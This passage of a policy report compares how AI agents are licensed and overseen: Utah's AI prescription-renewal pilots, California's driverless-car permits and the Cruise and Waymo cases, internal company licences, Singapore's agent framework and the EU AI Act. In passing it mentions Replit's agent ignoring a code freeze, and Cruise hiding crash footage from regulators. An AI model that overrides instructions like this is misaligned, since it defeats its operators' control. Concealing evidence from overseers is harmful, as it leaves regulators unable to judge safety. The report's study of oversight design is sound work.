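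Reports of Nolla's later stages differ. KDXU describes daily reviews followed by a weekly sample, while the office's page and HealthDay describe a monthly sample in the third stage. The office also wants Nolla's 95% agreement to hold "across hundreds of cases", which is hard to reconcile with a first stage of 100 patients unless each receives several prescriptions.

Doctronic's first gate was originally weaker. The signed agreement required 250 patients in total, fewer than two per medicine on average, so a run of blood pressure renewals could have been enough for antidepressants to pass too. The office later required 250 prescriptions in each group of medicines, which is an improvement, but a group can still include very different drugs. Doctronic's list puts aspirin in the same class as apixaban and rivaroxaban, blood thinners that can cause dangerous bleeding. If the office uses those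 classes, 250 uneventful aspirin renewals could help rivaroxaban pass the gate.

### Reports, insurance and ending a pilot

Doctronic must report monthly how many requests its AI accepted and denied, how often physicians agreed, and what users complained about. It must also report any harm from a renewal "of which Participant becomes aware", but the agreement sets no deadline for this. Nolla's rules are stricter. It must report a severe adverse event, a data breach or a critical system failure within 24 hours, and any of these returns the pilot to full physician review.

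The office says that before enrolling a patient, companies must self-insure or buy malpractice cover that includes the AI's mistakes. Doctronic's 2025 agreement has no such clause, but according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, the company bought insurance that holds the AI to the same standard as a physician.

Under their agreement, either the office or Doctronic can end the pilot at any time and for any reason. If Doctronic misses an obligation, the office can ask for a plan to fix the problem and cancel the agreement if the plan is inadequate. A company that breaks the law or its agreement can be removed immediately and face the usual penalties. The relief also ends if the law changes and the parties cannot agree on new terms.

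Doctronic's first 12 months ended in October 2026. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) still described the service as open in mid-November, so the office has presumably extended the agreement.

### The medical board's objections

Utah's Medical Licensing Board, which advises the Division on doctors' licences, learned of the Doctronic pilot only after it had started. On 20 April the board asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately, in a request signed by 11 of its 14 members (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). The board argued that every refill requires a fresh clinical decision about the dose, side effects and whether the drug still works, and that patients who keep refilling without one may stay on the wrong treatment for years.

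The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) replied that several medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch, and that it was already safe because a physician checked every renewal. This answered the demand for an immediate suspension fairly well, but it barely covers the later stages, when physicians stop checking renewals beforehand. The board's chair, Alan Smith, had told a meeting in March that he feared nothing would happen "until we have some deaths", according to KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026).

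The dispute changed the programme. The state removed flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, and butalbital, a headache medicine, from Doctronic's list. The board now has a working group that discusses proposals with the office. Nolla met the board before its pilot began, and a physician the board chose oversees the reviews of Nolla's prescriptions.

The American Medical Association (AMA) has a broader objection. Its chief executive, John Whyte, worries that the state will move from renewals to diagnostic tests, according to Reason's *Utah's AI Prescription Experiment Faces Resistance From the Medical Establishment* (2026). Nolla's pilot, in which an AI assesses a condition and chooses the treatment, came less than four months after that report. Nolla's chief executive, Luis Wenus, replies that acne creams carry much less risk than many other drugs and mostly cause redness, dryness or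 peeling. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz has called its AI "infinitely safer than a human doctor", which no published result supports. His co-founder Matt Pavelle makes a better argument in Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, saying that failure to take prescribed medicines causes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States, so delays in renewing them can also do harm.

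Academic critics have focused on the AI's access to patient records and on liability for its mistakes. Researchers writing in JAMA Internal Medicine, quoted by Nonalgorithmic, found no evidence in the public documents that the system can read a patient's laboratory results or a physician's notes. They also report that Doctronic's terms of service cap damages, require individual arbitration and deny that any physician–patient relationship exists. The office says its agreements prohibit companies from broadly disclaiming liability, but the agreement Doctronic signed in 2025 contains no such ban.

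The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered the missing records in its *Policy Memorandum* of May 2026, comparing the pilot with what clinicians usually know when they renew a prescription. The comparison is fair because, as Doctronic says, clinicians often renew without speaking to the patient, though a patient's regular clinic can at least look up the last blood test.

In *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), Michelle Mello of Stanford warns of "scope creep", in which a company changes an approved system without facing the same scrutiny. Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, wants a licensing framework for medical AI. According to The Insider's *В штате США Юта ИИ будет выписывать рецепты без надзора человека*, a Russian summary of Associated Press reporting, legislators in Iowa and Idaho are preparing bills to license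 such services.

### Results so far

Utah has published results from the first five months of Doctronic's pilot, which TechTarget summarised in *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the rest. Physicians agreed with 91% of the recommendations and considered 69% of the escalations appropriate.

| What the AI did | Physician agreed | Physician did not |
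|---|---|---|
| Recommended renewal (720) | 655 | 65, where the physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result |
| Escalated to a physician (280) | 193 | 87, where the physician thought the AI was too cautious |

The 65 renewals matter most because, without a physician's check, they would have gone to the pharmacy. Many would probably have been harmless, but the physicians did not think they knew enough to sign them. Doctronic's 91% would also fall short of the 95% that Nolla has to reach.

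Nonalgorithmic cites later data that the Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained and KUER published in October. These show that the AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 refill requests from January to September. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier 72% recommendation rate, unless that rate leaves out requests that patients abandoned or that failed the identity check. If only completed renewals count towards the 250 per group, at most two groups can have reached the second stage.

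Doctronic has publicly claimed 97% agreement with doctors and no adverse events. Ten volunteer clinicians are now reviewing its figures for the state. They flagged 13 renewals for safety concerns, and in each case both reviewing physicians disagreed with the AI. Those 13 are just over 2% of the nearly 600 completed renewals, but the rate among reviewed renewals would be higher if the clinicians reviewed only some of them.

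About three months into Doctronic's pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy had reported no serious safety incidents on its status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic had analysed the cases in which its AI and the physicians disagreed, and rated them as minor-to-moderate risk at worst. The office admitted that it had no robust evidence of benefits, since it had left most of those measurements for later stages. Nolla does not seem to have published any results from its live pilot yet.

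### What the pilots can and cannot show

The first stage is a good way to find out whether the AI follows the guidelines, how often it escalates unnecessarily, and which medicines cause disagreements. It also lets physicians stop a bad prescription before anyone takes it. The agreement rate is a weaker measure of safety, because the physicians judged Doctronic's recommendations on the information the AI had gathered. Suppose the woman taking levothyroxine says her last blood test was fine, but she has forgotten that the clinic asked her to come back about it. The AI approves the renewal, the physician reads the same answers and approves it too, and the mistake is recorded as agreement.

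Physicians may also approve too readily, as the testers of coding agents did. Doctronic's physicians work for the company whose product they are checking. The volunteer clinicians are more independent, as Nolla's board-chosen overseer should be. A stronger check would have some physicians decide cases with the patient's full medical record and without seeing the AI's answer.

Rare harms are harder to detect, because a few hundred cases can easily include no one with a reaction that affects one patient in several thousand. Such harms matter less for acne cream than for a blood thinner, so Nolla's short list protects patients better than its 500 reviewed cases do. A random check of 5% of renewals will also include only about one in 20 of the AI's errors, and the physician will see them up to a month late.

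Doctronic will never hear about some harms. A patient who goes to hospital with internal bleeding will tell the hospital, which has no reason to tell Doctronic. Someone whose heart failure slowly worsens on an outdated prescription may not connect the two. Doctronic reports only the harms it knows about, so "no adverse events" partly reflects how many patients complained. Nolla's weekly check-ins are better, but a patient who stops answering might have clear skin, a bad rash or no further interest in the app. The companies could telephone a random sample of the patients they lose contact with, and the state could check insurance records for those patients' later hospital visits.

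Neither pilot has a published comparison group. If 1% of Doctronic's patients had a problem with their medicine, Utah would not know whether that was better or worse than with ordinary renewals. Nor could it tell how many patients the service had kept from running out of pills, which is the benefit Doctronic claims. Doctronic's benchmarks cover approval, agreement, escalation, satisfaction and speed. An annual review is supposed to look at clinical outcomes, but only in the third stage. The state could learn much more by offering the service first to a randomly chosen group of eligible patients and following all eligible patients for a year.

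The system may also change while the state is studying it. In its proposal, Doctronic promises to update its clinical guidelines regularly and use patients' outcomes to train the AI. The office must approve changes to the proposal in writing, but the agreement does not clearly require approval for a new model that does the same job, even though replacing the model would make the earlier results out of date.

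## California's permits for driverless cars

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) has licensed self-driving cars since 2014 and has allowed them on the road with nobody at the wheel since 2018, whereas Utah has let AI do licensed work for less than a year. A driverless car is an AI agent, since the passenger only names a destination and the car chooses when to brake, turn and change lanes. A company needs a permit to run one on a public road. The DMV has taken permits away from two companies, Pony.ai and Cruise, and in November 2026 it barred a third, Waymo, from the state's freeways.

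The DMV published a draft of the current rules in August 2024, made a formal proposal in April 2025, revised it twice after public comments and adopted the final version on 28 April 2026 (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026).

### Four permissions

A company that wants to run robotaxis needs three DMV permits, one after another. It also needs permission from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates passenger transport. The table covers ordinary cars. California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* sets the rules for the two testing permits, and its *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* sets the rules for the third.

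| Permission | What the company may do | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Testing with a safety driver | Test on public roads with a trained person in the driver's seat. Members of the public may ride, but only for free. | Trials under controlled conditions, drivers with good records, $5 million to cover claims, and a safety case |
| Testing without a driver | The same, with the driver's seat empty | 50,000 autonomous miles with a safety driver, a report on collisions, hard braking and system failures, a safety case that also covers remote support, and a plan for police and firefighters |
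| Deployment | Operate outside a test programme | 50,000 autonomous miles without a driver, a report on collisions, hard braking and cars that got stuck, and a safety case |
| Passenger service (CPUC) | Charge for rides | The DMV's permit and a passenger safety plan |

Each DMV permit is a promotion gate controlled by an outside authority. Supervision loosens in stages, as in Utah's pilots, but the company must file a new application for each stage. California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a briefing for legislators, reports that 36 companies have permits to test with a driver and six have received permits to test without one. It describes Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, as the only company with a deployment permit.

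The new DMV rules leave the CPUC's requirements unchanged, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). A second regulator gives a city another place to object, though the objection may fail. In January 2023 San Francisco's transport authority asked the CPUC to refuse Waymo citywide commercial service, citing 911 calls about driverless cars blocking traffic. That August the CPUC let Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, expand to commercial service around the clock.

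The 2026 rules also allow driverless heavy trucks in the state, which need 500,000 test miles at each stage. The Teamsters union is suing the DMV over the rules, according to CBS News' *Teamsters sue California DMV over driverless truck rules*.

### What the test miles and the safety case show

Fifty thousand miles is roughly four years of driving for an ordinary American, which is enough to expose a car that drives badly but far too little to measure rare harms. A car that seriously injures someone once every million miles on average would have about a 95% chance of completing the 50,000-mile test without doing so. Waymo's cars drove 61.5 million miles between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, an average of more than 50,000 miles a day.

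The miles must also come from across the car's operational design domain (the roads, speeds, weather and hours the company designed it for), which is the regulator's version of an operating envelope. But the rules for ordinary cars set no minimum for each condition, so a company could drive most of its miles on dry, quiet streets and only a few in heavy rain.

The safety case, the company's argument that its cars pose no unreasonable risk, has to cover risks that test mileage doesn't reveal. It must address both functional safety, which concerns failures such as a broken sensor, and safety of the intended function, which concerns a car without faults that misjudges the road, for example by treating a closed lane as open.

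The company submits a "comprehensive description" of the safety case and its evidence, which may not include all the evidence. The DMV can ask for more and consult outside experts, and whoever signs each plan or report does so under penalty of perjury. The company does the testing, and the deployment rules don't require a DMV official to ride in the car or set it a test.

The DMV has also changed what companies must report. They used to report every "disengagement", when the software or the test driver switched off autonomous driving for safety reasons. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that stakeholders wanted a narrower measure, to avoid reports on routine events unrelated to safety. Companies now report malfunctions that stop the system from driving reliably. This removes irrelevant events from the figures, but it may also leave out cases where a test driver took over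 because the car made a bad decision, if nothing malfunctioned.

### What can change without a new permit

Testing permits last two years, but a deployment permit has no expiry date. The company needs fresh approval to:

- change the level of automation
- add a type of road
- raise the top speed by more than 15 miles per hour
- enter a new area
- drop a restriction, such as one on bad weather
- add a vehicle model
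- change the days or hours of operation

An ordinary car also needs 25,000 more test miles and an updated safety case. A company that wants to add freeways to a permit for city streets must therefore show that its cars can handle them.

Software updates are not on the list. One good reason is that a company that finds a dangerous fault should fix it that night, and under the federal ATO, patches can be delayed while they wait for an official. The DMV also makes companies promise to release the updates that safety requires. But an update that fixes one fault can introduce another, and the company can install it across the fleet without asking for approval. The DMV can suspend a permit immediately if a car has automated functions that the application did not disclose, but this power does not clearly cover new software that performs the same functions differently.

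The DMV asks for the software version of each test car and can demand it again when investigating an incident, which helps establish which version was driving at the time.

### The Cruise suspension

Days after the CPUC's decision in August 2023, Cruise's cars blocked emergency crews and froze at intersections, and one collided with a fire engine. At the time the DMV could only suspend or revoke a permit. It negotiated instead, and Cruise voluntarily halved its fleet.

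On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, knocked her into the path of a Cruise car and fled. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. Then it tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7 miles per hour, according to Smart Cities Dive. She suffered traumatic injuries. Pulling over is sensible after many collisions because it clears the road, so the car was probably doing what its designers intended in a situation they had not planned for.

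According to the DMV's suspension order, reproduced in a filing at the California Public Utilities Commission (2023), Cruise did not show the DMV footage of the car's second movement or disclose that the car had moved again after its first stop. The DMV learned of the movement from another government agency, asked for the full video and received it on 13 October. The Assembly's briefing mentions claims that Cruise had paused the video before the second movement.

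On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's deployment and driverless testing permits. California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) said that the order took effect immediately and that there was "no set time for a suspension". The department's main reasons were that the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented their safety.

In June 2024 Cruise agreed to pay the CPUC $112,500 for failing to give it full information about the crash. In September 2024 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car-safety regulator, imposed a $1.5 million penalty on Cruise for leaving the dragging out of its crash reports. In November 2024 Cruise admitted to the Justice Department that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine.

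These add up to about $2.1 million, a small sum for General Motors. The suspension almost certainly cost more. Cruise never regained its permit to run cars without a driver. General Motors said in late 2024 that it would stop funding the business, and the announcement that the robotaxi service would not return came in February 2025. General Motors may have had reasons besides the suspension to leave an expensive business.

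### What the regulator relied on

The DMV could not have judged the crash without the missing footage, and it learned that the footage existed partly by luck. The 2018 rules did not require companies with deployment permits to send the state their crash reports, although federal rules required the reports and companies sent them to the DMV anyway. The new rules require companies to send them to the state, even if the federal government drops its own requirement. The DMV can also suspend a company that ignores a request for information.

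A gap remains in the recording rules, which require each car to store sensor data from at least 30 seconds before a collision and the company to keep it for three years. The Cruise car dragged the pedestrian after the collision, so a recorder that met only this minimum could have missed the most important part of the incident. The DMV can ask for video of the whole incident, but the company may not have recorded it.

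The penalty for concealing an incident has to be heavier than the penalty for the incident itself, or a company has a reason to hide things. Under the new rules, the DMV can suspend a permit immediately if the company has misrepresented any information about the safety of its driving system. Nobody can say how the DMV would have treated Cruise if the company had disclosed everything on the first day, because the department also judged the cars unsafe. But if Cruise had been honest, it could at least have asked for a partial restriction like the one it had in August.

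The DMV's power to impose an immediate ban matters more for software than for human drivers, because every car running the same software shares its faults. A company can ask for a hearing, which the DMV must hold within 21 days, but the ban stays in force in the meantime.

Since July 2026 the police have had a smaller tool, the notice of noncompliance, which an officer can issue to the company after seeing its driverless car break a traffic law. Ahmed Banafa, an engineering professor quoted in CBS News' *Driverless cars in California can now get traffic tickets*, thinks this will force companies to improve. The Assembly's briefing expresses more doubt because the notice carries no set penalty, whereas a human driver pays fines and can lose their licence after enough tickets. After a traffic stop, the officer leaves the notice in the car or gives it to the company's representative, and the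 company has 72 hours to pass it to the DMV, or 24 if the officer marks it as urgent. After Cruise, it seems unwise to depend on the company to report its own violations. The police could send the DMV a copy of every notice, as the rules already require when there is no stop.

Breaches of other duties do have consequences. Companies must answer emergency officials' calls within 30 seconds and order their cars out of an emergency zone within two minutes of a message. The need for the first rule was clearly shown during a blackout in San Francisco in December 2025, when Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more and one dispatcher was on hold with the company for 53 minutes. *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders* (Moon, 2026) reports a further rule that will penalise a company whose cars block emergency crews for more than 30 minutes.

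### Waymo and the freeways

Incidents involving Waymo's cars soon tested the DMV's new power to restrict a permit without suspending it. Waymo began carrying passengers on California's freeways in November 2025. It paused these rides in May 2026 after its cars drove into construction zones, recalled its software in June and returned to the freeways in July, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026). On 5 November three of its cars entered a closed section of US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day another tried to pass Highway Patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (2026).

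On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state. It called them an "imminent hazard", which the rules define as a substantial likelihood of severe injury if operations continue while officials investigate. The DMV acted although nobody had been hurt in the November incidents. Waymo then paused freeway rides in its other markets, where the DMV has no authority.

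A partial restriction suits this case well. Waymo claims 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, and that may be true of its driving overall even if it has a dangerous weakness around roadworks. The ban keeps Waymo off freeways but leaves the rest of its service running, including more than 1,000 robotaxis in Los Angeles alone, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026). Under the old rules, the DMV would have had to suspend the whole permit or negotiate, as it did with Cruise.

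It also shows that a fix can fail. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026) reports that, according to the DMV, the November incidents happened despite an earlier restriction and after Waymo had taken corrective action. Routine reporting might not have revealed this, because a driverless car that enters a closed lane and drives out again without hitting anything or getting stuck may not belong in any of the regular reports. The DMV would have to learn about it from the police or the public, or by asking the company directly.

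### Would a driving exam work better?

*Driver's licenses for autonomous systems* (Pfotenhauer, Wentland and colleagues, 2026) suggests that familiar licensing routines, such as driving exams, may build more trust in autonomous systems than technical checklists. This is plausible, since most adults know what a driving test involves and very few will ever read a safety case. San Francisco has had permits for driverless cars for years, yet in a University of California, Berkeley survey only 51% of the city's pedestrians and cyclists and 47% of its other drivers trusted the cars. Permits have evidently not persuaded everyone, but this does not show that an exam would.

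Trusting an exam is only useful if the exam is reliable, and a short exam is weaker evidence about a car than about a person. An examiner who sees a learner stop properly at one set of roadworks can reasonably assume that the learner knows what cones mean. Software may handle 49 closures correctly and fail at the next because the cones are in an unusual pattern. A car that mishandles one closure in 50 has about an 82% chance of handling all ten closures in an exam correctly.

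A test result also goes out of date faster for a driverless car than for a person, because a company can replace the software in every car overnight. Even very small software faults can matter. In October 2021 a Pony.ai test car hit a road divider and a traffic sign less than 2.5 seconds after its driving system shut down. NHTSA traced the shutdown to a tiny rounding discrepancy that the software could mistake for an error in the car's location. An examiner who had ridden in the car the day before would probably have noticed nothing wrong.

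Driving software can be tested as often as needed. An examiner could run each major update through thousands of simulated road closures overnight, then watch it handle a few dozen real ones with a safety driver on board. The examiner would have to keep the scenarios secret and change them regularly, or companies would tune their cars to pass. A pass would cover every car running the same software until the next major update, which would need its own test.

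An exam of this kind would add independent evidence, which the current permits lack. The 50,000 test miles sample far more behaviour than any exam could, but the company drives them and writes the report. Waymo's freeway ban is a good opportunity for the DMV to try an exam. The DMV has said it will review evidence from Waymo that the cars can recognise construction zones and emergency vehicles. Before it reopens the freeways, it could also choose some closures that Waymo has not seen and send an official to watch.

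## Internal licences and external approval compared

The DMV could take Waymo's cars off California's freeways without Waymo's agreement. No outside body has comparable power over the kitchenware retailer's refund agent, which runs for as long as the retailer's managers want it to. The cases also differ in who writes the criteria, who sees the evidence and what happens to anyone who hides it.

| Case | Who sets the criteria | Who judges | Who sees the evidence | Who bears the loss | Who can withdraw permission | What follows concealment |
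|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal ATO | NIST, with choices by the authorising official | The authorising official | The agency, and other agencies if the official agrees | The agency and the people who depend on the system | The authorising official | Loss of the ATO, and perhaps a fraud claim against a contractor |
| Retailer using the Forum's template | The retailer | Its deployment owner and risk owner | Its own staff | The retailer and its customers | The same two owners | Whatever discipline the retailer chooses |
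| UK bank | The bank, within regulators' expectations | Its validators and a senior manager | The bank, and supervisors who ask | The bank and its customers | The bank, though the FCA can intervene | FCA action against the bank or the manager |
| Microsoft's employee agents | Microsoft | Specialist reviewers or an automatic rule | Microsoft | Microsoft, its staff and possibly its customers | Microsoft's administrators | Quarantine or deletion of the agent |
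| AIUC-1 certificate | AIUC | An accredited auditor and AIUC | The auditor, AIUC and any buyer the vendor shows it to | The vendor, its insurer, the buyer and the buyer's customers | The buyer, since the certificate permits nothing | Possible loss of the certificate or of insurance cover |
| Utah's prescribing pilots | The state and the company, by agreement | Two state bodies | State officials, who publish some of it | Patients, the company and its insurer | The state, at any time | Removal from the pilot, and the usual penalties |
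| California's driverless cars | The DMV, in public rules | The DMV, and the CPUC for paid rides | The DMV, which can ask for more than the company files | Road users, the company and its insurer | The DMV, immediately | Suspension and fines |

Outsiders bear some of the loss in every row, but only Utah and California require a company to get an outsider's agreement before its agent starts work. AIUC is also an outsider, but the vendor pays for its certificate and the buyer can ignore it.

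The federal official works inside the agency but makes no money from releasing a system, and tends to err towards refusing, which is one cause of the long waits for an ATO. How lenient a licensor is likely to be therefore depends on what the signer stands to gain, and whether the signer works inside the organisation is only a rough guide to that.

The last column shows the widest differences. An engineer who hides a failed test from the retailer's finance director might lose their job. If the engineer and the finance director hide it together, customers would probably learn of it only through a lawsuit, because nobody outside the retailer has a right to see the test. In California, a company that misrepresents its safety evidence can lose its permit, as Cruise did.

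### Who gains and who pays

The main objection to internal licences is that the organisation granting the licence profits from the agent while other people bear part of the harm. Suppose the retailer's agent wrongly refuses 2% of the 240 small requests it receives each day, or about five. At an average of $20 per request, the retailer keeps roughly $96 a day that it owes customers, or about $35,000 a year. It loses some business when some of these customers shop elsewhere, but it bears the full cost of overpayments. The finance director therefore has a strong reason to demand evidence that the agent doesn't overpay, and much less reason to ask how often it wrongly refuses requests.

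The same problem can be much more serious at a bank. Suppose a bank expects an agent to save it £200,000 a year, and the agent has a 1% chance each year of causing £50 million of harm. The expected harm is £500,000 a year, more than twice the saving. But if the bank would pay for only a fifth of the harm, its own expected loss is £100,000 a year, so it can still expect to gain £100,000 a year by signing.

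If *p* is the chance of an accident, *H* the harm it would do and *s* the share of the harm that the licensor pays for, the licensor expects to gain whenever its saving exceeds *s* × *p* × *H*. The total expected loss is *p* × *H*. The conflict of interest matters most when the saving falls between these two amounts. This calculation leaves out benefits to customers, such as a borrower getting an answer in one day instead of nine. A bank doesn't collect all of those benefits, so it can also license too few agents.

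Competition makes the problem worse. Adam Schiff, a Democratic senator from California, told a conference in October that there is "too much profit motive" for developers of the most powerful models to police themselves (MeriTalk, *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*). He also described a collective action problem in which companies that put safety first risk falling behind. A retailer could face the same pressure if it spends six months testing its agent and a rival spends a week, because customers will see the rival's lower prices long before they see the mistakes its agent makes.

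Schiff was responding to an accord that the heads of the leading AI companies signed with President Trump in September. According to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), the accord relies largely on voluntary measures, such as safety assessments by internal and external auditors, and Trump has encouraged "self-policing". Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, joined a coalition that asked the Senate the same month for government standards and mandatory, independent audits. The coalition argued that voluntary transparency reaches "only as far as tech companies will allow".

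The coalition's letter concerns models whose failures could be catastrophic, so its case for binding standards doesn't fully apply to a retailer's agent that handles kettle refunds. Its point about transparency still applies, because the retailer decides which of its test results anyone else will see.

### What an organisation can do that a regulator cannot

Defenders of internal licences can answer that the organisation knows its own work. A retailer knows how many of its refunds are under $50, which products break in the post and which stories fraudsters tell. A regulator would know none of this, and a single refund limit for every shop in the country would be too high for some and too low to be useful for others. But this knowledge only helps if somebody looks for it. PocketOS, for example, did not know how much its own token could do until an agent used it.

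An organisation can also license agents one workflow at a time, which a regulator could not do for every agent. Pentagon staff built about 103,000 agents in under five weeks. At one day per agent, a single government reviewer would need about 470 working years to assess them all. External approval therefore has to be limited to a small number of uses, with the rest left to internal licences, or cover whole platforms without checking what the individual agents do.

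Internal licences also let a company act faster. The retailer's duty manager can cut off the payment key within minutes, and the owners can lower the agent's limit the same afternoon. Waymo paused its own freeway rides about six months before the DMV banned them. But a company that pauses on its own also decides when to resume, and Waymo resumed too early, in July.

The most important reply is that the law can make the licensor pay for more of the harm. Courts can hold a company liable for what its agent does, and California has removed the defence that the AI acted autonomously. British regulators can act against a named senior manager. In the bank example, signing stops being profitable once the bank expects to pay for more than 40% of the harm, so liability can change the decision without making the bank pay for all of it.

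Liability works badly for harms that are very small or very large. Few customers will sue over a $20 refund. A company that causes £50 million of harm may not have £50 million, and compensation cannot undo a death. Insurance helps companies pay, but it can also make them less careful. If an insurer covers the whole £50 million, the bank loses little by signing the licence unless the premium rises with the risk of that particular agent. Personal accountability applies in even fewer cases, because an ordinary retailer has no managers whom a regulator has vetted or can discipline for a careless licence.

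### The case against external approval

In 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asked Congress for an agency to grant and revoke licences for AI projects above a certain scale. A former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses the US airwaves, argued against the idea in Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024). He had overseen more than three million licences and thought they had ended up protecting the companies that held them. Broadcasters originally had to promote competition and a diversity of voices in return for their licences, but the industry gradually got those duties weakened or removed.

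His practical objection was that licensing large developers would miss everyone else. Anybody can download an open model and adapt it, just as anybody can set up an illegal radio station. The FCC once shut down a station made up of a laptop and a cheap transmitter in a Brooklyn attic. He expected "pirate AI" to be at least as easy to set up.

This objection is strong against licensing models but much weaker against licensing what people do with them. An unlicensed driverless car is easy to see on a public road, and an unlicensed prescribing agent still needs a pharmacist to accept its prescriptions. Khawam (2026) makes a similar point about models in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, arguing that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, but the government can still apply controls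 at the right chokepoints. An agent that works entirely inside one company has no such chokepoint, which is another reason to leave most office agents to internal licences.

The effect on competition is harder to judge. Approval is a fixed cost, so it weighs more on small firms. A $2 million permit would add $20 to the cost of each ride for a company that sells 100,000 rides, and 20 cents for one that sells ten million. In California, 36 companies may test cars with a driver and only Waymo may deploy them without one. That could be because the rules keep competitors out or because few companies have a good enough car, and it's impossible to tell which from the number of permits alone.

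Utah's agreements, by contrast, let two startups into a market that had been closed to them. External approval restricts competition when the activity was previously open to anyone, but it can add competition when the alternative is a ban.

Brookings did not propose leaving the matter to companies either. The former FCC chairman wanted a new federal agency and standards for the effects of AI that would bind everyone, licensed or not. His model was the FCC's rule for devices that emit radio signals, which applied even to a talking Tickle Me Elmo toy. The rule limited the interference a device could cause but did not dictate how the device worked.

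Standards of this kind would suit refunds well. Under a rule that an agent must not refuse a valid claim, the retailer could choose how to comply. But somebody has to check whether the agent meets the standard, and for a driverless car it is better to check before it carries passengers. Brookings and the supporters of licensing therefore disagree mostly about which harms justify a check in advance.

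External approval also depends on what the applicant discloses, as the Cruise case showed. Regulators who are blamed for accidents are seldom blamed for delays. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that governments may reasonably review powerful models before release, as they have long done for technologies with both civilian and military uses. She says that a proper process, unlike mere discretion, has published thresholds, time limits, clear outcomes and somebody accountable for them. She points out that the government has long published the key lengths that trigger a review under encryption export rules, while keeping its assessment methods secret.

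### Rules that stop short of permission

Governments have also tried to influence companies' decisions without requiring prior approval. Singapore's technology and media regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), launched a framework for AI agents on 22 January 2026. According to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*, it applies to any organisation that deploys agents in Singapore. Compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

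The current version of IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) dates from 20 May and draws on comments from more than 60 companies. It is much like a set of instructions for writing an internal licence. Under the framework, an organisation judges risk by the actions the agent can take, whether they are reversible and how autonomous the agent is. It then limits the agent's tools and access, and assigns clear responsibilities to people inside the company and at its suppliers. It tests the agent, releases it gradually and keeps monitoring it.

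IMDA also separates what an agent may do, which it calls the "action-space", from the agent's autonomy. It adapts its autonomy scale from Feng and colleagues, but reduces their five levels to four by combining the level where the user shares the work with the level where the agent consults the user. The boundary between consulting a user and asking for approval is still blurred.

The framework is more useful on human approval. IMDA wants organisations to audit their approvers regularly, and the May version adds that they should track how often approvers override the agent and how long they take to respond. At the retailer, these records would reveal a supervisor who approved 50 payments in a row at four seconds each. The May version also distinguishes structural controls and fixed rules from controls written into an agent's instructions. That difference mattered when Replit's agent ignored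 a code freeze.

IMDA has asked companies for feedback and case studies, but no one checks whether they follow the framework, and a company that ignores it loses nothing directly. The framework may gain influence later, if a court or a large customer asks why a company skipped precautions that its own government had published.

The EU's AI Act is binding, but it leaves much of the assessment to companies. The Act classes some uses as "high-risk", including recruitment, exam marking and assessing a person's creditworthiness. For most of these uses, the provider, meaning the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, assesses the system itself. It checks its documentation and quality controls against the Act, signs a declaration and applies the CE mark. An outside body must take part for some biometric systems and for products that already need an outside check, such as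 many medical devices. A provider can also decide that a system on the high-risk list is not high-risk, for example because it only does a narrow procedural task, but it must record its reasons.

Deployers, the organisations that use the system, must follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to competent people with the authority to act, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If they find a serious risk, they must stop using the system and tell the provider. Public bodies, and companies that score people's credit, must also assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before first using it.

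The retailer's refund agent probably falls outside the high-risk list, but a payment-break agent that estimates how likely a borrower is to default may well be on it. If a bank in the EU built that agent itself, it would be both provider and deployer, and would assess its own work in both roles. The Act adds a public authority that can demand the file afterwards and order the system off the market.

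The system relies on companies' own records, so it is odd that the maximum fine is lower for giving the authorities misleading information (€7.5 million or 1% of worldwide turnover) than for breaching the main duties (€15 million or 3%). An authority could fine a company for both, but only if it discovers the breach that the misleading information concealed.

None of this yet binds companies with high-risk systems. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for the listed uses to 2 December 2027, and for AI built into regulated products to 2 August 2028. A European bank that licenses a payment-break agent now can choose whether to follow the Act's method for almost a year.

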